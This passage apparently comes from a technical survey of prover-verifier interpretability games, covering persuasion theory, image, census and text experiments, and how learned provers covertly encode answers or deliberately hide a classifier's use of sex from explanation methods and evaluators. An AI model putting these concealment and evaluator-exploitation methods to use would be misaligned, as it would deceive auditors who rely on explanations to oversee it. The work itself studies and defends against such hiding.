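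Milgrom's proof is more general. At equilibrium, every seller does at least as well as they would by revealing everything, because that option is always open. But the buyer's estimates must be right on average, so no seller can do better than that. Hence every seller reveals everything that matters to the buyer. The same process occurs in the two-message game, where each proof of a 1 makes blanks more suspicious. Milgrom also notes a Nash equilibrium in which the buyer ignores the seller and the seller reveals nothing useful, like the bad equilibrium of Anil and colleagues. He excludes it by requiring the buyer to act sensibly on any report, whereas Anil and colleagues exclude theirs by having the verifier commit first.

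Full disclosure fails if the buyer can take in only k of the N facts. If the facts are independent given the quality, there is an equilibrium in which the seller shows the k most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that each hidden fact is no better than the worst one shown. A prover that is allowed to show only a few pixels is in a similar position.

### The best rule for partial evidence

Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, ask which evidence a listener should accept in that case. Their speaker has the same goal as Anil and colleagues' prover, to get a "yes" regardless of the truth. The listener commits to a rule meant to produce as few mistakes as possible.

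One example has five facts, each equally likely to support the speaker or not. The listener wants to accept if at least three do, but the speaker can show only two supporting facts. Accepting is correct in 16 of the 32 equally likely combinations.

| The listener accepts | Completeness | Soundness | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two facts | 1 | 0.375 | 10 of 32 |
| Two neighboring facts | 0.94 | 0.75 | 5 of 32 |
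| Two facts from the same group: {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5} | 1 | 0.75 | 4 of 32 |

The last rule never rejects a deserving speaker, because any three facts include two from the same group. It wrongly accepts a speaker only when exactly two facts support the speaker and both are in the same group, which happens in four combinations.

Glazer and Rubinstein use what they call the L-principle to prove that no rule does better. Suppose exactly facts 1, 2 and 3 support the speaker, who can then show 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Each pair can also be shown in a case where only those two facts support the speaker. If the listener rejects all three pairs, the deserving speaker loses, but if the listener accepts any of them, an undeserving speaker can win by showing it. So the listener makes at least one mistake among these four cases. There are ten such groups of cases, one for each set of three facts.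 Each undeserving case belongs to three groups and each deserving case to only one, so three mistakes can cover at most nine groups. Every rule therefore makes at least four mistakes.

The best rule is partly a convention. Given any two supporting facts, the right answer is "yes" with a probability of 7/8 (87.5%), because only one of the other three needs to be favorable too. Facts 1 and 2 are no better as evidence than facts 1 and 4, but the listener accepts the first pair and rejects the second. The evidence is also weaker because the speaker chooses which facts to show. Under this rule the listener accepts in 20 cases and is right in 16 of them, or 80%. In the boat and island example, the prover's choice strengthened the evidence because that prover was trying to help.

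In this model, the listener gains nothing by deciding at random. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies an earlier model in which the listener chooses which of two facts to check. Randomness often helps there because the speaker can't predict the check. The verifier in the graph task benefits from random questions for the same reason.

### Where learned players differ

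In both the economic models and the classification game, the speaker can leave things out but can't fake them. But the listener's skepticism works in the economic models because the speaker always wants the same thing. A cooperative prover wants a different answer for each class, so the verifier has no reason to be skeptical.

Skepticism is also justified only if the speaker is competent. Milgrom's buyer can treat silence as bad news because a seller with good news would have shared it, but a half-trained prover may leave out the blue plus because it failed to find it. Trusting the prover too much is a more dangerous mistake, since a verifier trained against a weak prover may learn to accept evidence that a stronger one could easily produce for the wrong answer.

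A verifier may abandon even a good rule if it keeps training. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that when there are finitely many cases and the listener only accepts or rejects, the best rule is always part of some equilibrium without commitment. But that equilibrium can depend on exactly how the speaker breaks ties. In their example, a television producer wants a guest with firm views. A candidate is a hawk with probability 0.2, a dove with probability 0.2, a pretender with probability 0.3, and otherwise ignorant. Pretenders can sound like either hawks or doves. The best rule is to invite anyone who sounds like a hawk or a dove. If pretenders choose evenly between the two, the producer is happy to keep the rule, since a candidate who sounds like a dove is more likely to be a real dove (0.2) than a pretender (0.15). If they all pose as doves, the pretenders (0.3) outnumber the real doves (0.2),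 and the producer would rather turn away anyone who sounds like a dove. The pretenders have no reason to prefer one pattern to the other, so a learning prover could drift between them, and the verifier might then abandon a good rule unless it is frozen.

### When no perfect strategy exists

The L-principle applies to the classification game. Suppose that every patch the prover may show from a certain boat photograph also occurs in some island photograph. Then the verifier must fail on the boat or on at least one of those islands, however it is trained. Larger features can help, just as the listener would make no mistakes if the speaker could show three facts. The smaller the features, the less likely a perfectly complete and sound strategy is to exist, and without one the equilibrium theorem of Anil and colleagues doesn't apply.

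A verifier that commits first will still choose the rule with the fewest errors, but that rule needn't rely on informative features. By the same principle, the verifier in the fish and fruit dataset must fail on at least one image containing fish and at least one containing fruit. The uninformative code fails on only two images, so no rule makes fewer errors.

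## Experiments on images and tables

In the fish and fruit dataset, a prover limited to one item has nothing informative to show. Real data usually contain more informative features, and experiments can test whether training finds them. Wäldchen and colleagues ran such experiments on census records and small images of handwritten digits. In both datasets, the same feature occurs in many inputs, so one can check how informative it is without relying on their lower bound on precision.

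### How the players learn

The verifier is a neural network that outputs a probability for each class and one for "Don't know!". Each prover chooses a mask, which is a set of at most k pixels that stay visible. All other pixels get a fixed gray value or random values before the verifier sees the image. Training uses two losses:

- **Cooperative loss:** −log P(correct class), for the cooperative prover's pixels
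- **Adversarial loss:** −log(P(correct class) + P("Don't know!")), for the adversary's pixels

The cooperative prover tries to lower the first loss, and the adversary tries to raise the second. The verifier tries to lower the weighted sum

(1 − γ) × cooperative loss + γ × adversarial loss,

so γ sets how much soundness counts relative to completeness.

The photographs of boats and islands show why γ matters. Suppose the cooperative prover shows sea for every boat and the adversary shows it for every island. If the verifier assigns probability p to "boat" when shown sea, its loss on that patch is proportional to −(1 − γ) log p − γ log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 1 − γ. "Boat" therefore gets a probability of 25% when γ = 0.75, but it would get 75% when γ = 0.25, and the adversary could then pass off every island as a boat. Wäldchen and colleagues keep γ above 0.5 whenever they want good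 soundness.

The experiments use two main kinds of prover. The first is an optimizer that searches for the best mask separately for each image. It uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which at first lets pixels be partly visible, adjusts the mask for up to 200 steps, and then keeps the k most visible pixels. The second is a U-Net, a type of network designed to divide images into regions. It learns from the training images and then produces a mask in a single pass. A hybrid version pairs a cooperative U-Net with an adversarial optimizer.

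The verifier first learns to classify whole images. After that, training alternates between masked and whole images, and if the prover is a network, it learns at the same time.

The cooperative optimizer's objective includes the correct class, so the optimizer requires the class even for test images. Completeness therefore measures whether the prover can justify a known answer, which isn't quite the same as accuracy on new images. This isn't a drawback for an audit, because the auditor already knows the decisions.

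### A classifier that tries to hide its use of sex

In the census experiment, the classifier's task is to "hire" only men. The prover may show one entry from each person's record, and it incurs a penalty β for showing the entry labeled "sex". The experiment tests whether the prover and classifier can discriminate and conceal it.

Wäldchen and colleagues first removed the columns for relationship and marital status, which are strongly correlated with sex, and one column with no useful content. That left 11 columns, including sex. They balanced the data and used 19,564 records for training and 9,826 for testing. The verifier was a small network with one hidden layer, and both provers were optimizers. For runs that required soundness, the researchers kept the version with the highest completeness among those with soundness of at least 0.9.

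| Soundness required | Penalty β | Entry the prover shows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | Sex | The verifier discriminates openly |
| No | 3.5 | Education for men, hours per week for women | The verifier discriminates covertly |
| Yes (γ = 0.67) | 3.5 | Sex | The verifier discriminates openly |
| Yes (γ = 0.67) | 10 | Other entries | Accuracy falls to 0.45 |

The second row is a clear case of encoding in a trained system. Every record lists education and working hours, so the adversary can reverse the code by showing education for a woman or working hours for a man. Once training includes the adversary, the code stops working, and the prover must either accept the penalty for showing sex or lose much of its accuracy.

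Wäldchen and colleagues describe 0.45 as close to chance and conclude that the discrimination has ceased. That conclusion seems too strong, because the verifier can abstain. Whenever the cooperative prover's entry leads to a wrong answer, the adversary could have shown the same entry. If the adversary finds all such entries, which should be easy with only 11 to try, a soundness of 0.9 means that the verifier names the wrong sex for at most 10% of people when the cooperative prover chooses the entry. It names the right sex for 45%, so when it names a sex at all, it is right at least 82% of the time. An ordinary classifier can predict sex from the other columns with 75% accuracy. The penalty probably made the discrimination less effective without ending it.

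With relationship and marital status left in the data, accuracy at β = 10 rises to 71%. The prover mostly shows the relationship entry. The theory allows this because that entry is real evidence of sex, the class here, and the penalty applies only to the sex column.

The soundness threshold of 0.9 is also too low for the bound to be very useful. When the prover shows one of 11 entries, κ is at most 11. Even with perfect completeness and a perfect adversary, this limit guarantees a precision of only 1/(1 + 11 × 0.1), or 0.48. Guaranteeing a precision of 0.9 from the same limit would require a soundness of about 0.99.

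### Six methods that failed the same test

For comparison, Wäldchen and colleagues tried to hide a classifier's use of the sex column from six standard explanation methods: Integrated Gradients, Saliency, DeepLift, DeepShap, Guided Backpropagation and Input × Gradient. Each method scores how much each column contributed to the answer of a trained classifier that reads the whole record. All six gave the sex column the highest score on an honestly trained classifier, which predicted sex perfectly.

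The researchers then trained a separate classifier against each method, adding a term to the loss that penalized a high score for sex and rewarded high scores for other columns. These classifiers still predicted sex with over 98% accuracy, but none of the methods strongly highlighted the sex column. Without that column the best accuracy was 75%, so the classifiers must have used it.

These methods are easy to fool because the classifier can use a column while keeping that column's score low. In the prover-verifier game, the verifier never receives an entry that the prover hides. But this isn't enough protection, because the pair trained without an adversary hid its use of sex just as successfully through education and working hours.

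Two other popular methods, LIME and SHAP, have a different weakness. They test a classifier on artificial variations of a record, so a dishonest designer can make it appear unbiased on the variations while it discriminates on real records. Wäldchen and colleagues argue that this trick fails against their design because the cooperative prover works only with real records. The adversary can attack any special behavior that affects real records.

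### Counting features in handwritten digits

To test the bound on MNIST digits, Wäldchen and colleagues trained players to distinguish 2s from 4s and 6s from 9s. For each feature that the cooperative prover showed, the researchers searched the dataset for other images with the same feature and counted how many belonged to each class. In one example, all 13 images that shared a feature taken from a 4 were 4s, and in another, all 16 images that shared a feature taken from a 2 were 2s.

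The measured precision was always above the bound. The two were close for large masks, but the bound fell sharply for very small ones. One reason is that with few pixels, the verifier tended to fail on one of the two digits while still recognizing the other. The bound uses the completeness of the worse class, so if the verifier recognizes 95% of 6s but only 40% of 9s, the guarantee can't exceed 0.4, however informative the features are. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest training the verifier to keep completeness similar for both classes.

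The bound was tightest when both provers were optimizers or both were networks. In the hybrid version, which paired a cooperative network with an adversarial optimizer, the bound was too pessimistic because the network had to apply what it had learned from training images to new ones, while the optimizer could search each test image directly.

The close match for large masks is weaker evidence than it looks, because large features rarely recur. Suppose the count includes the image that the feature came from. Then a feature found in no other image has a measured precision of 1, whether or not it is informative. A completely uninformative feature would score 0.75 on average if two images shared it, and 0.54 if 13 did. The counts are therefore most reliable for small masks, where the bound is loosest.

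Wäldchen and colleagues take the results as evidence for their assumption that κ and α stay within constant limits. The measurements show that these provers found informative features, but they are weaker evidence about κ, which depends on the worst set of features anywhere in the dataset, including sets that no prover used. A dataset could have a very high κ and still pass this test if the provers never found the code during training.

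### Measuring the encoding

Wäldchen and colleagues also trained players without an adversary on the digits 1 to 5 and measured how much information the prover's choice of feature conveyed about the class. This measure, *cooperative information*, is the uncertainty about the class that remains when one knows only that the image contains the feature, minus the uncertainty that remains when one also knows that the prover chose it.

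The second kind is hard to measure directly, but the verifier's error rate P_e limits it. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, it is at most H_b(P_e) + P_e log₂(C − 1) bits, where C is the number of classes and H_b is the entropy of a coin with bias P_e. This gives

I_coop = max(0, H(class | the input contains z) − H_b(P_e) − P_e log₂(C − 1)).

In the boat and island example, seeing the sea leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and the verifier is never wrong, so I_coop is 1 bit. With five digits, suppose the visible pixels leave 1.5 bits of uncertainty but the verifier is wrong only 5% of the time. Fano's inequality limits the remaining uncertainty to 0.39 bits, so at least 1.11 bits must have come from the prover's choice of pixels.

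Without an adversary, the error rate stayed low even for small masks, while the pixels themselves became less and less informative. I_coop was therefore positive, and the players were encoding. This happened whether the cooperative prover was an optimizer or a network. Jethani and colleagues also found digits encoded in the position of a single pixel. Together, these results show that ordinary cooperative training leads to encoding without anyone intending it.

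When the researchers added an adversary and soundness was above 95%, I_coop fell to zero, even for small masks. The verifier also made more mistakes with small masks, as expected if it could no longer rely on a code. An I_coop of zero doesn't by itself rule out encoding, because it is only a lower bound, which gets weaker as errors increase. At an error rate of 20%, Fano's limit is 1.12 bits, so a good deal of encoding could go undetected. The features chosen in these runs left little uncertainty about the class, which is better evidence against encoding.

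### Ten training runs

Three-player training could be unstable, because each player's best strategy changes as the others learn. Results varied little across ten runs on 6s and 9s, whether the provers were optimizers, U-Nets or one of each. They varied most with small masks, where no perfect strategy exists and the players moved back and forth between better completeness and better soundness. Setting γ above 0.5 helped by consistently pushing the players toward soundness.

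When the verifier resists every mask, an adversarial network gets no useful signal and its training diverges. If the verifier later becomes exploitable, the network needs time to recover, whereas an optimizer can find the weakness at once.

To avoid this, Wäldchen and colleagues tried giving each class its own network, trained to convince the verifier of that class on any image. The cooperative prover used the network for the correct class, and the adversary used whichever other network was most convincing. This version was much less stable than the others, perhaps because each network had to both help and mislead the verifier.

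Because the bound doesn't require an equilibrium, researchers can also stop an unstable run at a good moment and measure completeness and soundness then.

### An earlier contest over pixels

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST six years before the Merlin-Arthur paper appeared at a conference. Two players argued about which digit an image showed, with one assigned to be honest and the other to lie. They took turns revealing one nonzero pixel at a time to a judge, up to a total of four or six. Each player was a tree search, not a trained network. It simulated 10,000 continuations per move and used the judge to evaluate the outcomes.

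In the main version, the liar had to name a false digit before the first move, and the judge then compared only the two claimed digits. An image counted as a win only if the honest player beat all nine possible lies. In a harder version, the liar did not name a digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, no commitment | Honest wins, liar commits first |
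|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment helped so much because a liar who hadn't committed could switch to whichever false digit best fit the pixels revealed so far. Moving second was also an advantage. With six pixels and commitment, the honest player won 90.4% of the time when the liar moved first and 87.4% when the honest player moved first.

The successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players could reveal only nonzero pixels, which prevented an honest player from refuting an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would have ink. What counts as a feature can therefore determine which truths a prover can demonstrate.

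Because the judge was trained in advance, the players couldn't have developed a code with it. But both players searched for whatever influenced this particular judge's output, so some wins may reflect quirks of the network instead of good evidence.

### From pixels to concepts

Larger photographs are a much harder test. *Neural Concept Verifier* (first posted in 2025, published at ICML in 2026) trained pixel-based Merlin-Arthur classifiers on several image collections and compared them with its own design, in which the provers select concepts.

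For real photographs, the concepts are the 10,000 most frequent one- and two-word phrases in a large collection of image captions. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, scores how well each phrase fits the photograph, and the provers pass 32 of these scores to the verifier. For computer-generated scenes of simple objects, another program describes the objects with 64 entries, and the provers pass 12 of them to the verifier. Both programs stay fixed while the provers and verifier learn. Unlike the optimizers in the digit experiments, the cooperative prover receives only the concepts and not the class, so completeness equals ordinary accuracy.

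CIFAR-100 contains photographs of 100 kinds of things, and ImageNet-1k contains photographs of 1,000. COCOLogic sorts photographs by logical rules about their contents, and the two CLEVR-Hans datasets do the same for generated scenes. The results are averages over 10 or 20 training runs.

| Dataset | Pixels: completeness | Pixels: soundness | Concepts: completeness | Concepts: soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
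| CIFAR-100 | 15.3% | 96.3% | 83.3% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet-1k | 35.1% | 99.7% | 67.0% | 99.9% |
| COCOLogic | 42.6% | 97.7% | 75.4% | 97.9% |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 96.6% | 99.99% | 98.9% | 100% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 97.6% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 100% |

The pixel version does well on the generated scenes and badly on photographs, although its soundness is high throughout. On CIFAR-100 it names the right class for fewer than one image in six, so the verifier avoids errors largely by abstaining. Using concepts instead of pixels raises completeness close to the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, which scores 81.5% on CIFAR-100, 76.0% on ImageNet-1k and 65.8% on COCOLogic. It also cuts training time on CIFAR-100 from more than a day to about 20 minutes.

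The comparison somewhat favors concepts over pixels. On CIFAR-100, the pixel prover could show 32 of 1,024 pixels, each covering one tiny spot. Every concept score depends on the entire photograph, and CLIP had already been trained on a vast number of captioned images. Some of the concepts are also class names. For example, the concepts most often chosen for photographs of candles were "candle", "candles", "advent", "yen" and "cover". If a verifier answers "candle" because CLIP gave the concept "candle" a high score, that concept faithfully explains the verifier's decision, but it doesn't explain what in the photograph led to the score. The concepts chosen for cowboy hats, "fedora", "cowgirl", "rodeo", "southwestern" and "boots", were more helpful.

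Limiting the verifier to 32 concepts reduced its performance modestly on ImageNet-1k, from 77.1% with all 10,000 scores to 67.0%. With only four concepts, it still reached 56.0%. But using fewer concepts could make training unreliable. With eight concepts on CIFAR-100, completeness had a standard deviation of 22 points across ten runs, so at least one run must have performed very poorly.

### What the adversary contributed

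*Neural Concept Verifier* also varied γ. At γ = 0, with no adversary in the verifier's training, completeness stayed high, but soundness fell to 37.9% on CIFAR-100, 10.4% on ImageNet-1k and 51.8% on COCOLogic. Once γ was above zero, soundness recovered almost completely and completeness hardly changed.

That is a surprisingly easy recovery. If both provers had used the same uninformative features, a small γ should have left the verifier easy to fool, as the calculation for the patch of sea shows. Perhaps the concepts included many informative features, so the verifier could reject misleading selections with little loss in performance, or perhaps the adversary, a network trained alongside the verifier, was weak. Freezing the verifier and attacking it again, as Anil and colleagues did with theirs, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

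The experiments with misleading training data show another limit on the adversary. In one version of CLEVR-Hans, an irrelevant detail, such as the color gray, accompanies a class in training but not in the test. Trained only on such images, the concept verifier scored 94.2% on the three-class test, slightly below the 95.0% of a similar nonlinear classifier trained without provers. The paper's text reports the best test accuracy for its method in every setting, but its table shows this exception. When 105 of the training images (1%) lacked the misleading pattern, the concept verifier scored 97.1% and the other classifier 94.8%.

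As with the water in the boat photographs, the adversary can't expose a misleading pattern that has no exceptions in the data. If the data contains a few counterexamples, the adversary can use them, and training then penalizes the verifier for relying on the pattern.

### Where precision can still be counted

With many classes, the precision bound applies only to each class against all the others, and *Neural Concept Verifier* doesn't calculate it. Counting precision directly isn't possible for the photographs either, because each feature consists of 32 exact decimal scores, and practically no two photographs share all 32. Counting is possible for the digits, but they are so simple that good results on them reveal little about the codes that richer images might contain. Wäldchen suggests using the structure of particular datasets to find a tighter limit on κ than the number of features in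 an input.

CLEVR-Hans, a dataset of generated scenes, may be the best dataset for a stronger test. Its concept entries take discrete values that recur from scene to scene, so researchers could count how often a selection occurs in each class. These counts would show whether the selected concepts are informative, without any assumption about κ. On the three-class version, completeness was 97.7% and soundness was 99.8% with only four entries visible. For a sample of scenes, a computer could try all 635,376 ways to choose four entries from 64, which would replace the trained adversary with a perfect one.

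## Experiments on text

Almost every review contains periods, commas and common words such as "the", which a prover can use to encode the class even though they are uninformative. Researchers have looked for such codes by comparing the words the prover shows with human highlights, training classifiers on the words it leaves out, using verifiers trained on random selections, and attacking trained verifiers with misleading selections.

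### Telling the prover the answer

In 2019, *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* tested a new "introspective" design that makes encoding especially easy. An ordinary prover chooses words without knowing which class they should support. In this design, a classifier first reads the whole review and predicts its class, and the prover receives that prediction along with the text. The researchers wanted higher accuracy, but they warned that the prover could simply pass the prediction on to the verifier.

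The task was to tell whether a beer review gave a positive or negative rating for appearance. In one version, the reviews also discussed smell and taste, and the prover could show 10% of the words. For about 1,000 of these reviews, annotators had marked the sentences about appearance. In a harder version, the reviews contained only the sentences about appearance, and the prover showed eight words on average. For this version, the researchers also measured how well a classifier could predict the rating from the words the prover didn't show.

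| Prover | Full reviews: accuracy | Full reviews: shown words in marked sentences | Appearance only: accuracy | Appearance only: accuracy from leftover words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 65.7% | 17.8% | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Ordinary | 82.1% | 86.1% | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Ordinary, with complement adversary | 83.5% | 86.5% | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Knows the predicted class | 87.1% | 68.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
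| Knows the predicted class, with complement adversary | 86.2% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 73.6% |

Giving the prover the predicted class raised accuracy on full reviews to within half a percentage point of the 87.6% reached by a classifier that had access to all the text. But almost a third of the words this prover showed came from sentences that weren't about appearance.

The leftover words are stronger evidence of encoding. In the appearance-only reviews, a classifier that read every word scored 87.1%, and one that read only the words left over by the prover that had access to the answer scored 85.8%. Removing random words lowered accuracy more. The ordinary prover showed about as many words, but leftover accuracy fell to 74.6%, so repetition in the reviews can't explain the difference. The prover that had access to the answer gave the verifier nearly all it needed while removing almost no useful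 information from the text.

Adding the complement adversary largely fixed this but lowered accuracy by one or two points. It made much less difference to the ordinary prover, which had shown weaker signs of encoding. That prover improved most clearly when it could show 20% of the words, and the share of marked words it found rose from 80.0% to 85.2%.

The researchers also looked for encoding in an ordinary pair, using a dataset with more positive reviews than negative ones and strict limits on length. In this experiment, the prover tended to show color words, such as "dark-brown/black color" for a positive review. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full text. With the complement adversary, accuracy was 80.4%, and the prover chose "huge tan" and "thick lacing" from the same review. The researchers interpreted the colors as a code that did not generalize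 to new reviews. But color is also part of a beer's appearance, so the color words may have been weak evidence rather than a code.

They then asked two evaluators to guess the rating from the leftover words and, after each guess, to say whether those words contained enough information.

| Prover | Correct guesses | Not enough to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.5% | 43.5% |
| Knows the predicted class, with complement adversary | 58.0% | 54.0% |

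If the leftover words contained no evidence, people would be right about half the time, so the second prover did better. But the two provers differ in two ways, and the comparison leaves out the design that had shown the clearest signs of encoding. Classifiers were also more accurate than people on the leftover words, scoring 74.6% and 73.6%, so those words contained some evidence that these readers missed.

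The complement adversary was also effective on a 19-class task in which the verifier had to name the relation between two marked words in a sentence. For the prover that knew the predicted class, it cut accuracy on the leftover words from 56.6% to 29.1%. It was less effective on AskUbuntu, where the task is to find related technical questions. Even with the adversary, the leftover words gave a ranking score of 48.4, almost as high as the 48.6 from the shown words. The researchers attribute this partly to their training schedule and partly to the questions, which contained more informative words than the prover could show.

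### Evidence for both sides

In the same year, Chang and colleagues tested their game, in which provers look for evidence for each class separately. For the class "positive", a cooperative prover selects words from positive reviews and an adversarial prover selects words from negative ones. The verifier estimates whether the words it sees came from a positive review. Another set of players does the same for "negative".

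In practice, one network per class plays both provers. During training it receives the true class, which determines whether it cooperates or deceives. In tests it doesn't receive the true class and always plays the cooperative role, so the network for the positive class searches every review for praise, and the network for the negative class searches every review for criticism.

To check the selections, they used Amazon reviews in which the customer had listed pros and cons separately. They trained on reviews with two or four stars, which were likely to contain some of each. When the prover argued for the true class, 68.7% of the words it selected for books and 70.0% for electronics came from the correct list, compared with 55.1% and 49.7% for the 2016 method of Lei and colleagues.

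On beer reviews, the new method agreed better with human highlights for appearance and palate but did much worse for aroma. Chang and colleagues suggest that the highlighted passages on aroma often mixed praise and criticism. A prover that looks only for praise would miss half of such a passage, and it might select praise of something else to reach its required length.

They also showed the selected words to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For beer, the workers had to name both the sentiment and which aspect of the beer was being discussed. Random guessing would get both right one time in six.

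| Words shown to workers | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the true class, Lei and colleagues' method: both answers right | 54% | 57% | 50% |
| For the true class, new method: both answers right | 59% | 42% | 68% |
| For the wrong class, new method: wrong sentiment chosen | 68% | 59% | 69% |

This check is useful because the workers had no chance to learn a code, so they could name the sentiment only if the words meant something to an ordinary reader.

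The last row shows how hard it is to achieve soundness with text. The prover could pick "really light body like water" from a positive review, or show only "bad" from "not bad". Both are real excerpts, and they mislead even people who share no code with the prover. An adversarial prover's success therefore doesn't prove that a verifier has learned a code. The verifier may be responding sensibly to real evidence for the other side.

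### Verifiers trained on random selections

The provers in these experiments trained alongside their verifiers. REAL-X, a 2021 method by Jethani and colleagues, instead uses a random-mask verifier, which trains on random selections and so can't learn the prover's code. The prover and verifier can train at the same time, but fully training the verifier first works about as well.

They used their random-mask evaluator, EVAL-X, to compare REAL-X with L2X and INVASE, two earlier methods that train a prover and verifier together. They also built a control called BASE-X, which uses REAL-X's optimizer but joint training. They tested all four on images and artificial data. The results for handwritten digits were:

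| Method | Accuracy of its own verifier | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same selections |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's 11.4% is close to chance for ten digits. The control shows that the random selections, not the optimizer, account for REAL-X's better result. But REAL-X has an advantage on this test because its prover was trained with a verifier that was itself trained in the same way as the evaluator. An evaluation by two radiologists avoids this problem. They ranked the four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the visible parts were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method, BASE-X, had 2.29.

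Random selections also help with features that only determine which other features matter, like the troponin level in the earlier medical example. In artificial datasets with one such feature, REAL-X always selected it, while the other methods selected it 24% to 62% of the time. But REAL-X also selected some irrelevant features, which made up 10.7% of its selections in one of these datasets, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

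### Words that fit the answer

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, tried to get encoded explanations past EVAL-X. They used a classifier that read full film reviews and was right 92.5% of the time. They counted how often each token (a word or part of a word) occurred in positive and in negative training reviews. Once the classifier had labelled a review positive or negative, their program showed the tokens from the review that were most typical of that class, ignoring how the classifier had reached its answer.

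| Tokens shown | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

An explanation counted as caught if EVAL-X scored more than 10% below the classifier. This test catches the single-token explanation but misses the ten-token one, where the gap is 8.8 points. A stricter threshold could create a different problem by also catching REAL-X, which had a gap of 7.1 points on the digits.

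They also tried choosing tokens to exploit the evaluator. Anyone with access to it can search a review for a token that produces the desired answer. To do this without access, they trained four imitations of the evaluator and chose tokens by majority vote among them. A single token chosen this way gave the real evaluator an accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 61.5% for the most typical token. REAL-X trains its prover to satisfy a random-mask verifier, so some of its success on EVAL-X could come from the same kind of exploitation.

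Whether the typical tokens count as encoded depends on the purpose of the explanation. Hsia and colleagues call an explanation encoded if a program produces it from the predicted class without using the classifier in any other way. Such tokens give no information about how the classifier works. But a word that occurs much more often in positive reviews than in negative ones is still evidence about the review, and Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to test evidence about the class.

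Even with that interpretation, accuracy is a poor measure. Suppose 60% of the reviews containing a certain word are positive, and the prover shows the word only when the review is positive. A random-mask verifier predicts "positive" each time and is always right. Yet with balanced classes the word carries only 0.03 bits of information, and the prover's choice supplies the rest. This would be visible in the verifier's average confidence of 60%, but not in its accuracy of 100%.

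The figures for film reviews fit this explanation. A verifier that always followed the selected tokens would repeat the classifier's mistakes and match its accuracy of 92.5%. With 100 tokens, EVAL-X scored 92.4%, which suggests that the tokens led it to the wrong answer on most of the reviews that the classifier had misclassified.

In 2024, Puli and colleagues formalized the objection by proving that EVAL-X and two other scores, ROAR and FRESH, do not rank explanations without encoding above those with it. ROAR retrains a classifier on edited inputs, so the classifier can learn the code. They also developed STRIPE-X, a score that ranks the explanations correctly.

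### False correlations in clean data

The prover that had access to the predicted class could easily encode it. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) explains how a code can start without that access. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, each containing a period and a comma. Early in training, the prover happens to show the period for 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones, and the comma for the rest. Although every review contains a period, 60% of the reviews for which the prover shows it are positive. The verifier receives only what the prover shows, so it learns to lean toward "positive" when it receives a period. The prover can then lower the pair's loss by showing the period for more positive reviews and fewer negative ones, which makes the period a better signal and leads the verifier to rely on it more. The correlation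 comes entirely from the prover's selection, so removing misleading patterns from the dataset can't prevent it.

Liu and colleagues give an example in which a trained prover showed only a period from a beer review and the verifier correctly answered "positive". They describe this example as cherry-picked. For broader evidence, they trained a prover only to select about 10% of each review, with no reward for accuracy. A verifier trained on those selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same selections, so they conclude that the verifier had learned meaningless patterns.

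That experiment is weaker evidence of encoding than it seems. The verifier did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorized the training texts, which requires no encoding. The 58% may also be too low, because the classifier had never seen such fragments in training. In the 2019 beer experiments, a classifier trained on random selections of the same length scored 65.7%, though that was for appearance, not aroma.

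### Attacking the verifier

They attack more directly, training an adversarial prover, or attacker, that can exploit such a code by showing the verifier the period from a negative review. The attacker had a high success rate against ordinary pairs trained on versions of beer reviews that Lei and colleagues had already cleaned of misleading correlations.

To fix the problem, Liu and colleagues train the verifier to assign equal probability to both classes on whatever the attacker selects. The prover and verifier otherwise train as usual, and the attacker keeps searching for new weaknesses. The attack success rate on beer reviews then fell to about 50%, which they interpret as the verifier guessing at random on neutral words. Because the verifier can't abstain, its soundness, as defined for Merlin-Arthur classifiers, would still be only about 0.5.

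Training toward even odds could also interfere with real evidence, because some negative reviews contain praise. Liu and colleagues work out how confident the verifier should then be. Let P be the share of positive reviews in which the prover shows a certain feature, and N the share of negative reviews in which the attacker shows it. With equally many reviews of each class, the verifier's best probability for "positive" is

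q = 1 − N / (2P + 2N).

Praise that appears in 60% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones gets a probability of 0.93. Even if the praise appears equally often in both, the probability is 0.75, so the verifier still gives the intended answer. Liu and colleagues present this as reassurance that the fix does not destroy real evidence.

The same formula exposes a weakness, because a period also appears equally often in both classes. If the prover shows it for every positive review and the attacker for every negative one, the verifier's best response is again 0.75, so the code would still work, but with lower confidence. The adversarial loss of Wäldchen and colleagues is stricter and, at equal weights, lowers the probability to 0.5. The fix still gives the prover a reason to switch to better evidence, to which the verifier would assign a probability closer to 1. The players apparently did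 switch in the experiments, since an attack on the old code would have succeeded every time.

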